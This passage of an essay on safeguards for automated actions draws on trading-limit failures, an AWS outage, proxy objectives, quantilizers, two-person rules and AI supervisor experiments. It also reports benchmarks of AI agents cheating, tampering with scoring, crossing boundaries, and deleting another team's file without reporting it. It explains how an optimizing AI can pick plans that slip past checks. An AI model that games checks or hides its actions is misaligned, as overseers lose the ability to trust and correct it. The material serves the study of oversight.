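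That is about $115 a trade, and the average trade was roughly 100 shares. Because the damage came from nearly 1,500 trades a second, a size limit on each order would have caught almost nothing, while a limit on the total would have caught it very quickly. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. At that pace, the account would have passed its limit within about a second.

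The effect of a limit also depends on which total it applies to. If Knight had subtracted its sales from its purchases, it would have counted only $350 million. Limiting the size of a position also doesn't set an exact limit on the loss, because a firm that sells shares short can lose more than it sold them for.

Knight's staff did not make up for the missing connection. The firm's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff then watched the position grow on a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers began sending faulty orders too.

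Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. An automatic cutoff could also do harm, since a false alarm at a firm of Knight's size would leave many customers unable to trade, possibly while prices were falling. That gives firms a reason to set their limits high. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, says on its *Market Access Rule* page that firms' common failings include setting unreasonable limits and not making sure that temporary changes are reversed.

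### Citigroup's blocks and warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for quantity instead of value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, or FCA, reports what happened to it in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024):

| Stage | Value |
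|---|---|
| Mistaken order | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | $248 billion |
| The trader confirmed, after overriding the warnings | $196 billion |
| The trading system refused, for missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic checks suspended during trading | $163 billion |
| Citigroup sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

A *hard block* stops an order, and the trader can't override it. Citigroup had hard blocks on sales of more than $2 billion or 200 million shares in any one company. These stopped the parts of the order that exceeded the limits but let the smaller parts through. The New York office also had a $4 billion hard block on the total value of an order like this one, but nobody had installed it in London. The FCA concluded that this block would have prevented the incident.

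A *soft block* is a warning that a trader can dismiss. The trader received 711 messages in a single window, which displayed 18 at a time. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks among them, and the rest were warnings. The trader dismissed all the warnings at once without scrolling down. One was about the order's total value, but a data feed had failed, so it showed only that the software could not find the total. The next window showed the total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

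Citigroup had reason to use warnings, since a large order may be legitimate and the trader usually knows whether it is. But warnings lose their effect when they appear too often, and a trader had said after an earlier incident that this one came up frequently. A warning is even less useful to an authorizer who can't judge the action. If the engineers are warned that 2.6 milligrams is unusually high and must choose whether to continue, they face the same question they couldn't answer before. The warning might still help them catch a typing error, such as 26 for 2.6.

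A rate limit that nobody had designed as a safeguard helped keep the loss down to $48 million. The trading software spread the sales over the whole day, so in 14 minutes it had sold less than 1% of what it received. The trader then noticed the mistake on another screen and, after several attempts, cancelled the order. One monitoring team did not pass on 284 alerts, and the other sent an email 20 minutes after the cancellation.

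Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved too far from its level when the order arrived, so the limit was measured from a fixed starting point. Citigroup had loosened the limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since. The control suspended only 8 orders, and the FCA says it would have suspended more at 5%. The PRA says that in another Citigroup system, traders changed a size limit about 985 times in roughly a year without the required approval, although only 31 of the changes were increases.

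A block can also fail without anyone noticing. In 2021, Citigroup switched off a check that duplicated one elsewhere, and a software bug disabled several others, including the check for repeated orders. The firm then sent an exchange about 600 orders a second, more than a million in all. Its monitoring staff received no alert, because the alerts came from the check that was off, and it was the exchange that discovered the problem.

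After the 2022 incident, Citigroup returned the price control to 5%, added the $4 billion block in London and lowered the limit for each company's shares from $2 billion to $250 million. It also began blocking any sale larger than 95% of a share's average daily trading. The $4 billion limit leaves room for unusually large legitimate orders, but it is about 69 times what the trader meant to sell. A mistake that multiplied the order by 50 would stay under it, and only the limits on individual shares might catch it.

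### Amazon's missing floor

Limits can also apply to what remains after an action. On 28 February 2017, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) was trying to fix a slow billing system for S3, a storage service that many websites use. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, one part of the engineer's command was wrong, and it removed more servers than intended. A whitelist of people and commands would not have stopped this, because the engineer was authorized and followed an established procedure. Two other parts of S3 lost so much capacity that AWS had to restart them completely, and the service took more than four hours to return to normal. For the first two hours, AWS couldn't update its status page because the software for doing so depended on S3.

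AWS afterwards changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a part of the system below its minimum capacity. The minimum would have blocked the mistaken command without anyone having to work out what the engineer meant. Slower removal gives people time to notice a mistake that stays above the minimum. Neither change would necessarily help if somebody removed the wrong servers but left enough of them running. The minimum can also become outdated as a service grows. AWS had not fully restarted these systems in its larger regions for many years, and growth had made the restart slower than AWS expected.

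AWS couldn't forbid the command, because it routinely removes and replaces servers to keep S3 working. Removing them more slowly probably makes little difference to that work. The delay could matter much more if attackers had taken over some of the servers and engineers needed to disconnect them at once.

The plant has the same difficulty. A minimum dose of 1.5 milligrams and a cap on daily change would stop the AI from turning off the chlorine by mistake. But if a delivery of chlorine were contaminated, the engineers would need to stop the pump immediately, and both limits would prevent that. The utility could give them a switch that bypasses the limits and that the AI can't operate. That works if the engineers discover the contamination themselves, but if only the AI reports it, they face the same problem as with its warning about sewage.

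## What happens when the AI picks the best action that passes

The faulty orders at Knight and Citigroup were accidents, and nobody had picked them to fit the firms' limits. An AI that plans ahead compares many actions and proposes the one that scores best among those the gate will allow. A check that stops most accidents may stop far fewer actions chosen this way, even if the AI doesn't intend to evade it.

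Suppose the gate at the water plant runs each plan through a simulator and refuses any plan with a predicted harm above 4 units. Suppose also that every available plan would actually do 10 units of harm, and that the simulator's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 3. A single plan then has about a 2% chance of passing. But if the AI drafts 100 plans, each with its own random error, and submits the one with the lowest predicted harm, that plan has about a 90% chance of passing. The simulator is as accurate as before, but the AI has picked the plan whose harm the simulator underestimated most.

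The utility can correct for this by running the chosen plan through a second simulator whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. On average, the second prediction would be 10, and the plan would usually fail the gate. This doesn't help if both simulators leave out the same thing, such as the kidney clinic.

Selection can also change how often the chosen plan is harmful. If one in twenty permitted plans is harmful, a plan picked at random has a 5% chance of being harmful, and so does the cheapest plan if harm is unrelated to price. But if the harmful plans are also the cheapest, an AI that looks for the cheapest plan will pick a harmful one every time. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether plans that score well tend to do harm that the checks miss.

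### What the checks leave out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general reason to expect that they will. The things people care about often compete for the same limited resources, so an AI can get more of what its objective includes by taking resources from what the objective omits.

Their model describes each state $s$ of the world by $L$ attributes, such as clean water or low cost. People's true utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute, and so does resource use $C(s)$, which can't go above zero. When $C(s)$ reaches zero, the resources are fully used, and more of one attribute means less of another. People give a robot a *proxy*, an objective that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, and the robot keeps raising it as far as the resources allow.

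Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes but name only advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, leaving out the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The same formulas can describe a simplified water system. Let the four attributes be chlorine at the farthest tap, water pressure, control of by-products and protection of old pipes. True utility is the sum of their scores, and each score uses up its own square in resources:

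$$U=s_1+s_2+s_3+s_4,\qquad s_1^2+s_2^2+s_3^2+s_4^2\le 100.$$

Because the scores are squared, each further point takes more resources than the last. Sensors measure chlorine and pressure, so the AI's objective and the engineers' checks cover those two. Measuring by-products and pipes takes slow laboratory work, and both the objective and the checks leave them out. Suppose the plant has neglected chlorine and pressure, which score 1 each, while by-products and pipes score 7 each.

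| Chlorine and pressure, each | By-products and pipes, each | Checked total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the AI does what the city wants, and the true total rises from 16 to 20. After that, each gain in the checked total is smaller than the loss elsewhere. In the last step, the checked total rises by 0.14, while by-products and pipes together lose 2 points. An engineer who could see only the checked total would see it improve at every step, and a rule that it must never fall would allow every step.

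A fixed pass mark can fail in a similar way. Suppose the AI's goal is to save resources and the checks require a score of at least 5 for chlorine and for pressure. The passing plan that uses the fewest units takes 50 of the 100 and allocates none to by-products or pipes. The true total is then 10. The AI neglects the pipes because neither its goal nor the checks give it a reason to maintain them, not because it is hiding anything from the engineers.

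Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes settle at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. In the table that value is zero, which limits the loss. They also prove that the robot will eventually push utility below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, for every level of utility, the achievable states at or above that level form a bounded set that includes its own edges. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the resources or makes people worse off than that level. Second, at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns usually produce the first condition, because each further unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses.

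The result is about a robot that raises its proxy score as far as it can. A three-week change to one dose might end well before the true total starts to fall, and a plant with spare resources could raise its chlorine score without taking any from the pipes. The danger is greater when an AI manages the whole system for years and keeps finding small improvements.

### Remedies and their assumptions

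One remedy is to stop the robot from changing any attribute its proxy objective omits. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy correctly values the attributes it includes. Penalties for side effects have the same aim. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that it is hard to make a robot leave a large and partly unknown set of attributes alone. The restriction can also prevent the improvement people want. In the first row of the table, the plant is already using all 100 units, so the checked total can't rise while by-products and pipes stay at 7.

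People can also review the results at regular intervals and then revise the objective or switch the robot off. Reviews alone guarantee nothing, because in the worst case the robot could ruin the pipes before the first review for a tiny gain in chlorine. Switching such a robot off immediately gives the best guarantee.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it takes from the omitted attributes only to increase the named ones. At each review, people name the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. Close to the current state, any gain in the proxy is then also a gain in utility. The robot also has to change things slowly enough to stay close to that state until the next review, which is another reason for rate limits. In the table, naming chlorine and pressure works until all four attributes score 5, at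 which point the engineers would have to stop the AI.

The two remedies can also be combined. At each review, people name only the attributes that are most and least valuable per unit of resources, and the AI holds the others fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best achievable state, given the assumptions of both remedies. At the plant, the AI would first trade pipe protection for chlorine until both scored 5, then do the same with by-products and pressure, bringing the true total to 20.

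The reviews also require people to know how much of each attribute they have and what a little more would be worth to them. This is easier than judging a plan, because people are assessing present conditions instead of a forecast. But if the utility tests for lead once a year, weekly reviews will mostly rely on old information about the pipes. The reviews will also miss any attribute that nobody has thought of.

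### Choosing at random from trusted actions

In 2016, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented the *quantilizer*, a way to limit harm without identifying what the AI's objective omits. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the decisions experienced operators usually make. It ranks these actions by the AI's objective and picks one at random from the top fraction $f$. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/f$ times the expected harm of picking an action at random from the trusted distribution.

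The proof is short. Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the trusted distribution, and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding everything below the top fraction multiplies the probability of what remains by $1/f$, so $Q(a)\le\gamma(a)/f$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1f\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the operators' decisions causes a disaster. With $f=0.01$, the bound is 0.1 expected disasters per decision. The quantilizer can reach this bound if the disastrous decision is among the top-scoring 1%. That group contains ten of the 1,000 decisions, so the quantilizer has a one in ten chance of picking the disaster. An AI that always took the highest-scoring action might pick it every time.

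Nobody has to check the ranking, because the bound holds for any ranking, even a badly mistaken one. That makes the method attractive to engineers who can't follow the AI's reasoning. They only need to know where the actions came from and that the choice among the top ones was random.

The price is some loss of performance. If the operators' decisions have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the trade-off looks like this:

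| Method | Average score | Bound on expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the operators | 50 | 0.001 |
| Top 10% | 95 | 0.01 |
| Top 1% | 99.5 | 0.1 |

Going from the top 10% to the top 1% adds 4.5 points and makes the bound ten times worse. The loss is larger when operators would never take the best action. If nobody at the plant has ever set a dose above 2.4 milligrams, a quantilizer based on their records will never propose 2.6, even if the river requires it.

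People also have to trust the operators' average results, including any harm nobody has noticed. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes this condition exact. Let true performance be the stated objective $U$ plus an omitted part $I$. If $I$ is never positive, and the operators' actions give it an average of at least $-k$, the quantilizer's expected performance is at least

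$$E_Q[U]-\frac{k}{f}.$$

No strategy that departs equally far from the operators' behaviour has a better guarantee. But the guarantee fails if $I$ has no upper limit. A few enormous successes could then offset terrible failures in the operators' average, and the quantilizer might select the failures. If $I$ has no limit in either direction, Carey shows that only copying the operators guarantees anything.

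Repeated decisions weaken the bound too. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a disaster requires three particular choices in a row and the quantilizer picks each one separately from the top 10%, the sequence can become up to 1,000 ($10^3$) times as likely. The utility could instead pick once among complete three-week plans, but it would need a trusted collection of such plans.

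Carey gave quantilizers deliberately flawed objectives in three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a robot hop and playing pinball. Agents trained to maximise the flawed objective did well on it and badly on the real goal. Quantilizers beat them on all three tasks. Compared with simply copying human players, the quantilizer that used the top 1% was clearly better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball.

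It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer for a large AI system. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model, a model that produces new examples resembling its training data. That model would have to reproduce the trusted distribution accurately, including how rare the dangerous actions are. In a 2026 discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

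### How often agents pass a test and miss its purpose

Selection also happens during training, when developers reinforce whatever behaviour scores well on some measure. *Reward hacking* means scoring well in a way the developers did not intend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives a medical example that plainly involved no intent on the models' part. Researchers trained models to recognise pneumonia in chest scans, and the models learned to identify scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common. They did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

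In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results from tests for similar behaviour in agents, covering 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan counted a run as cheating if the agent tampered with the scoring, crossed a boundary it should have respected, or reached its goal in a way that undermined the goal. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It did well by the measure of free space, but it did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without reporting the deletion.

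| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences are large, but the individual figures are uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Even the lowest rate could matter in regular use. According to a Gray Swan report quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, agents meet opportunities to cheat "many times a day in ordinary work". At 0.8% per opportunity, an agent has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities.

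Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. On a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, while Gemini and DeepSeek models reached 75%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. *CheatBench* (2026), the paper on the benchmark, warns that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that the researchers planted.

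The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models cheated without being prompted to. It ran five models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit limits and used another AI model to look for breaches. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of up to 14.1% over 475 runs per model. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitoring model may have missed some cases.

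Better models may not solve the problem. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, but they cheat in more sophisticated ways. Instructions are also unreliable. In a 2025 test that Rogero cites, a model cheated in 80% of runs, both with and without a request not to cheat. But Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that simple instructions can sometimes be effective.

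All these evaluators knew what the tasks were for, so they could recognise a result that missed the point. The engineers would have more trouble. If the AI kept the chlorine reading at the farthest tap high by neglecting the pipes, they might find out only when lead appeared in the water. A gate could prevent the cheating in these tests that involved crossing a boundary. It might not prevent the deletion of the shared file, since an agent that has to free up space needs permission to delete things.

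### Limits that hold against a search

If a check guarantees something about every action that passes, the guarantee still holds for whichever one the AI picks. If no permitted payment can lose more than $10,000, the company can lose at most that much per payment, whether the AI picks payments at random or searches for the worst one. Caps on the total money at risk or on the kilograms of chlorine used in a day work the same way. These limits don't depend on the AI's reasons or on how many alternatives it considered.

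Other checks rely on a measurement that usually correlates with safety. Plans with a small simulated blast radius tend to do little damage, and a district with few complaints probably has decent water. These correlations hold for the plans people have seen before. An AI that searches thousands of new plans may find some that pass the check but are unsafe, and it will propose them if they also score well.

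Some limits are both exact limits and stand-ins. A cap on chlorine limits chlorine exactly, but it's only a rough stand-in for a limit on illness. A cap on total money at risk is exact only if it doesn't depend on estimates of what the company could recover.

Adding more measurements reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the AI's objective in the water example also covered by-products, the result would be three scores of about 5.8 and no pipe protection. The true total would be 17.3, compared with 14.1 when the objective covered two attributes and a best possible total of 20. The city would be better off, except for residents whose water comes through old lead pipes.

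Selection also affects where people should set an absolute limit. Accidents rarely reach the limit, but an AI that benefits from using its whole allowance may reach it every day. Even if the city expects doses near 2.0 milligrams, it should ask whether people could safely drink water dosed at 3.0 all year before it sets 3.0 as the maximum.

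## What a second signature adds

Engineers who can't judge a dose can still check, before they sign, that the request came from the water AI and not from an intruder, that the command going to the pump is the one on their screen, and that the dose is within the city's maximum. A careful person can answer each of these questions correctly, and a second signer may catch what the first one missed. Signatures help much less in deciding whether 2.6 milligrams is a wise dose.

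### What two-person rules are for

*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017) traces the practice to the protection of financial assets, long before anyone applied it to nuclear weapons. It is meant to stop any one person from reaching something valuable alone. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. A political leader has the authority to order their use, while people much lower down have the physical ability to use them. Dividing that ability among several people makes it more likely that they will act only on the leader's order. None of this requires the second person to judge whether the order is wise.

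The rule fails if one threat reaches both people. Pedersen describes a 2004 robbery in Belfast in which criminals threatened the families of two Northern Bank officials who held keys to the vault. Both men cooperated, and the robbers took £26.5 million.

Two people can also guard against mistakes if they know enough about the work. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026) requires both members of a team that handles a nuclear explosive to understand the task technically and be in a position to detect an incorrect or unauthorized act. For the most sensitive steps, somebody reads the procedure aloud, and both members watch while the team carries it out. They compare what they see with a written procedure that specialists approved beforehand. The engineers could do this for the pump settings, but they have no approved procedure for determining which dose the river needs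 this week.

### The arithmetic of two signers

Suppose each engineer misses 10% of rule violations, such as a command for the wrong pump. If their misses are independent, they both miss a given violation with probability $0.1\times0.1$, or 1%.

Now suppose half of each engineer's misses come from a shared cause, such as a faulty display that shows both of them the right pump when the command names another. That cause alone defeats both engineers in 5% of cases, so they jointly miss at least 5%. If $c$ is the probability that the shared cause operates, and $p$ is each signer's chance of missing a violation when it doesn't, then $n$ signers all miss it with probability

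$$c+(1-c)\,p^n.$$

Here $c$ is 5%, and $p$ has to be about 5.3% for each signer to miss 10% overall.

| Signers | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, if half have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

A third engineer looking at the same display adds almost nothing. The utility would gain more by giving the second engineer a separate display that reads directly from the pump controller.

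Specialists in human error have long allowed for dependence between people's actions. Yang and Park describe a standard technique for this in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. It sorts pairs of successive human actions into five levels of dependence, from zero to complete, and adjusts the second person's chance of failure accordingly.

It is hard to know which level applies to a real pair of signers. Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, found that high-hazard industries trust two-person checks despite a lack of evidence that they work. At a UK nuclear site, the checks had become habitual, and staff paid them little attention. Some staff assumed the other person would spot any error, and others were reluctant to question a senior colleague. If relying on each other raises each engineer's miss rate from 10% to 32%, the two together miss about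 10%, no better than one engineer who expects no help, even if their misses are otherwise independent.

The choice of signers matters too. If the AI can ask any of five engineers and needs only two approvals, a violation gets through when at least two of the five miss it. With independent miss rates of 10%, the chance of that is

$$1-0.9^5-5(0.1)(0.9^4)\approx 8.1\%,$$

compared with 1% for two named engineers. To avoid this, the utility could name the signers in advance and let either of them stop a proposal.

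All these figures concern violations that a person can recognize. For some, such as a dose above the maximum, a gate can check the limit and catch every violation, so human signatures add little.

### Approvals that carry no information

Checks on merits follow different arithmetic. Let $G$ mean that a proposal is good, $H$ that it is harmful, and $A$ that all the signers approve it. By Bayes' rule,

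$$\frac{P(G\mid A)}{P(H\mid A)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(A\mid G)}{P(A\mid H)}.$$

If approvals are statistically unrelated to merits, the last fraction is 1, and adding signers does not change the probability that the action is good.

Extra signers may still reduce the number of harmful actions, but only by reducing the total number of actions. If 5 of 100 proposals are harmful and each of two engineers independently signs 90% of them at random, about 81 proposals go ahead and about 4 of those are harmful, which is still one in twenty.

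Signers who know only a little can still reduce the risk, provided their errors are independent. Suppose each signs 90% of good proposals and 80% of harmful ones. Two signatures then lower the chance of harm from 5% to 4.0%, and ten lower it to 1.6%, but all ten would sign only 35% of the good proposals. The two engineers at the plant are in a worse position, because everything they know about next week's river comes from the same forecast.

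### Launch crews and what they authenticate

Nuclear launch crews carefully check the source of an order but don't assess its wisdom. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the president gives a command centre a code that proves the president's identity, and the centre sends the crews a message of about 150 characters. The message contains the strike plan, the launch time, and codes to authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. The crews compare the authentication codes with a set from a locked safe.

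Five two-officer crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. A launch takes votes from two crews, so the other three can't prevent it by refusing. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch. The officers don't know why the president gave the order or whether an attack is under way, so Knight-Boyle concludes that they have no basis for deciding whether the order is lawful.

Launch crews can't fully verify even who sent an order. Blair (2018) points out in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that crews assume a matching order came from the president, although the Pentagon's war room and its alternates hold all the codes in the message. A match shows that the sender had those codes. During the Cold War, Major Hering asked how a crew member could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. According to an account quoted in *Authenticating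 the Authenticators* (Schneier, 2011), the question has no good answer.

If the crews launched or refused according to their own opinion of the policy, the elected president would no longer control the decision, which is a good reason not to leave it to them. Knight-Boyle credits the codes, locks and paired keys with making an unauthorized launch extremely unlikely. Preventing an authorized but unlawful launch depends on the senior officers who receive the president's call, because they have enough information to question the order.

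Blair favours a proposal to require checks by two officials before any first use of nuclear weapons. The defense secretary would confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Blair warns that the legal check could become a rubber stamp unless lawyers work out firm guidelines in advance.

The utility could also split the checks between its two engineers. One could verify the source of the request and the command at the pump, while the other checked the limits. Each could concentrate on fewer facts, but only one person would check each fact. If each engineer misses 10% of violations, 10% would get through instead of 1%.

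### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit suffered the largest theft in the industry's history. McGrath (2025), in *Bybit just suffered the biggest attack in crypto history*, reported that the chief executive confirmed a loss of $1.4 billion. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the figure as $1.46 billion. *The Bybit Heist*, from the Wilson Center, reports that staff were making what was supposed to be a routine transfer between two of the exchange's own stores of funds.

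*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the transfer needed at least three signers, and that the transaction they authorized was not the one they saw. An expert quoted in *Communications of the ACM* says they approved it without verifying its full details on the separate device they used for signing. Three signatures gave little more protection than one, because the same false information misled all three signers.

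The signers needed to know whether the action they were signing was the action on the screen, which they could check without judging whether the transfer was a good idea. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security* concludes that signers should verify the raw data of a transaction as well as the display. Raw data can be hard to read, so signers may need a second program, independent of the first, to translate it.

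If the water AI writes the summary the engineers read, they should also see the command itself, through equipment the AI can't alter. The pump controller should accept only the exact command they signed. Otherwise the AI, or somebody who has broken into the system, could obtain two valid signatures for 2.6 milligrams and send a different command.

### How often people are involved

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), one of the few large studies of how people supervise agents, covers 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

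Claude made these classifications. When Anthropic tested them, Claude was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. Involvement also covers much more than approval. Claude could see the conversation leading up to each call, but Anthropic could analyse the calls only one at a time, not how they combined into longer sequences. A study like this could therefore count each of thirty small increases in a chlorine dose as reversible, even if residents had been drinking the water for a month.

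People also seem less involved when the work is more complex. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

Anthropic studied whole sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that users moved from approving actions to monitoring them as they gained experience, and argues that a legal requirement to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

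The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the interruptions suggest that many experienced users were still watching. Monitoring works for software partly because people can run the code and see whether it does what they wanted. Anthropic says the change may be slower, or take another form, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The water plant is one such case, and an engineer who is watching has even less reason than a signer to stop a dose that looks normal.

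### Saving attention for irreversible actions

If irreversible actions are as rare as they appear in Anthropic's figures, people could review only those. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day and a reviewer has one hour. Reviewing every call would leave 3.6 seconds for each. If only eight are irreversible, the reviewer can spend seven and a half minutes on each, enough to confirm a recipient and an amount and to compare the command with the display. Reviewers who receive eight requests a day may also take them more seriously than Citigroup's trader took the hundreds of warnings in a single window.

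This depends on classifying the actions correctly. If one irreversible action in ten is misclassified as reversible, the reviewer never sees it, however careful they are. Reversible actions can also do serious harm if they add up or if nobody notices in time to undo them, so they still need limits on size and rate.

More time helps reviewers check facts, but it doesn't help them judge merits they lack the knowledge to assess. The plan also suits some kinds of work better than others. For example, a chlorine dose can't be reversed once people drink the water, so reviewing only irreversible actions would still send every change of dose to the engineers.

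### AI supervisors before irreversible actions

Another AI could do these reviews. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested how well AI supervisors intervene in the simulated back office of an online retailer. Agents built on small models handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. The tasks contained traps, such as an outdated policy or a customer with the same name as another. A program compared the final records with the correct ones, down to the cent for refunds.

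The supervisor followed each recorded run step by step. Before every refund, cancellation, email or stock adjustment, and before the agent declared the task finished, the supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it with another. It could intervene only once per run and didn't know how the run would end.

Canale and Soulis measured the effect of each intervention. They restored the simulation to its state just before the chosen step, carried out the supervisor's action and let the same agent continue. They did this five times. They also ran five continuations with the agent's original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help. The effect of the intervention is the difference between the two success rates. The net score averages this effect over all runs and subtracts 5 points for each intervention.

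The test used 87 runs, of which 62 had failed and 25 had succeeded:

| Supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention | Gain in success on failing runs | False alarms on successful runs | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
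| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

The supervisors intervened in nearly all the failing runs and few of the successful ones, so their approval was evidence that a run would succeed. Gemini let 92% of the successful runs proceed without intervention, but only about 5% of the failing ones. The ratio of these two rates, which is the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, is about 19. If 5% of runs were going to fail, a run that Gemini approved throughout would have about a 0.3% chance of failing, assuming the same error rates held elsewhere.

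DeepSeek had also produced 41 of the 62 failing runs. Two copies of a model are likely to share some blind spots, but here one copy could still catch many of the other's mistakes. The checking copy reasoned at length before each decision, which may have helped.

GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in every failing run but raised the success rate by only 30.6 points. When Canale and Soulis showed it the same runs in full and told it that the runs had failed, its corrections raised success by 45.2 points. During live runs, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document or an order, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. The other three models that took both tests showed no significant difference between the two. A utility choosing an AI supervisor should therefore test it on live decisions rather than rely on how well it explains past failures.

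In ordinary use, most runs would presumably succeed, and false alarms would matter more. If 10 runs in 1,000 were going to fail, a supervisor with Gemini's rates would intervene in about 9 or 10 of those and in about 79 of the other 990. False alarms did almost no harm in the simulation, because the agents usually completed their tasks anyway. False alarms would be more of a problem if each one were referred to a person or delayed an urgent action.

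The experiment is small and covers only one simulated business. The agents' mistakes were honest, and the tasks had correct answers that a supervisor could work out from the company's policies and records. A similar supervisor at the water plant might notice that the AI had misread a sensor or used last year's dosing rules. But it would need its own forecast of the river to say whether 2.6 milligrams was the right dose, and the engineers could judge that forecast no better than the first.
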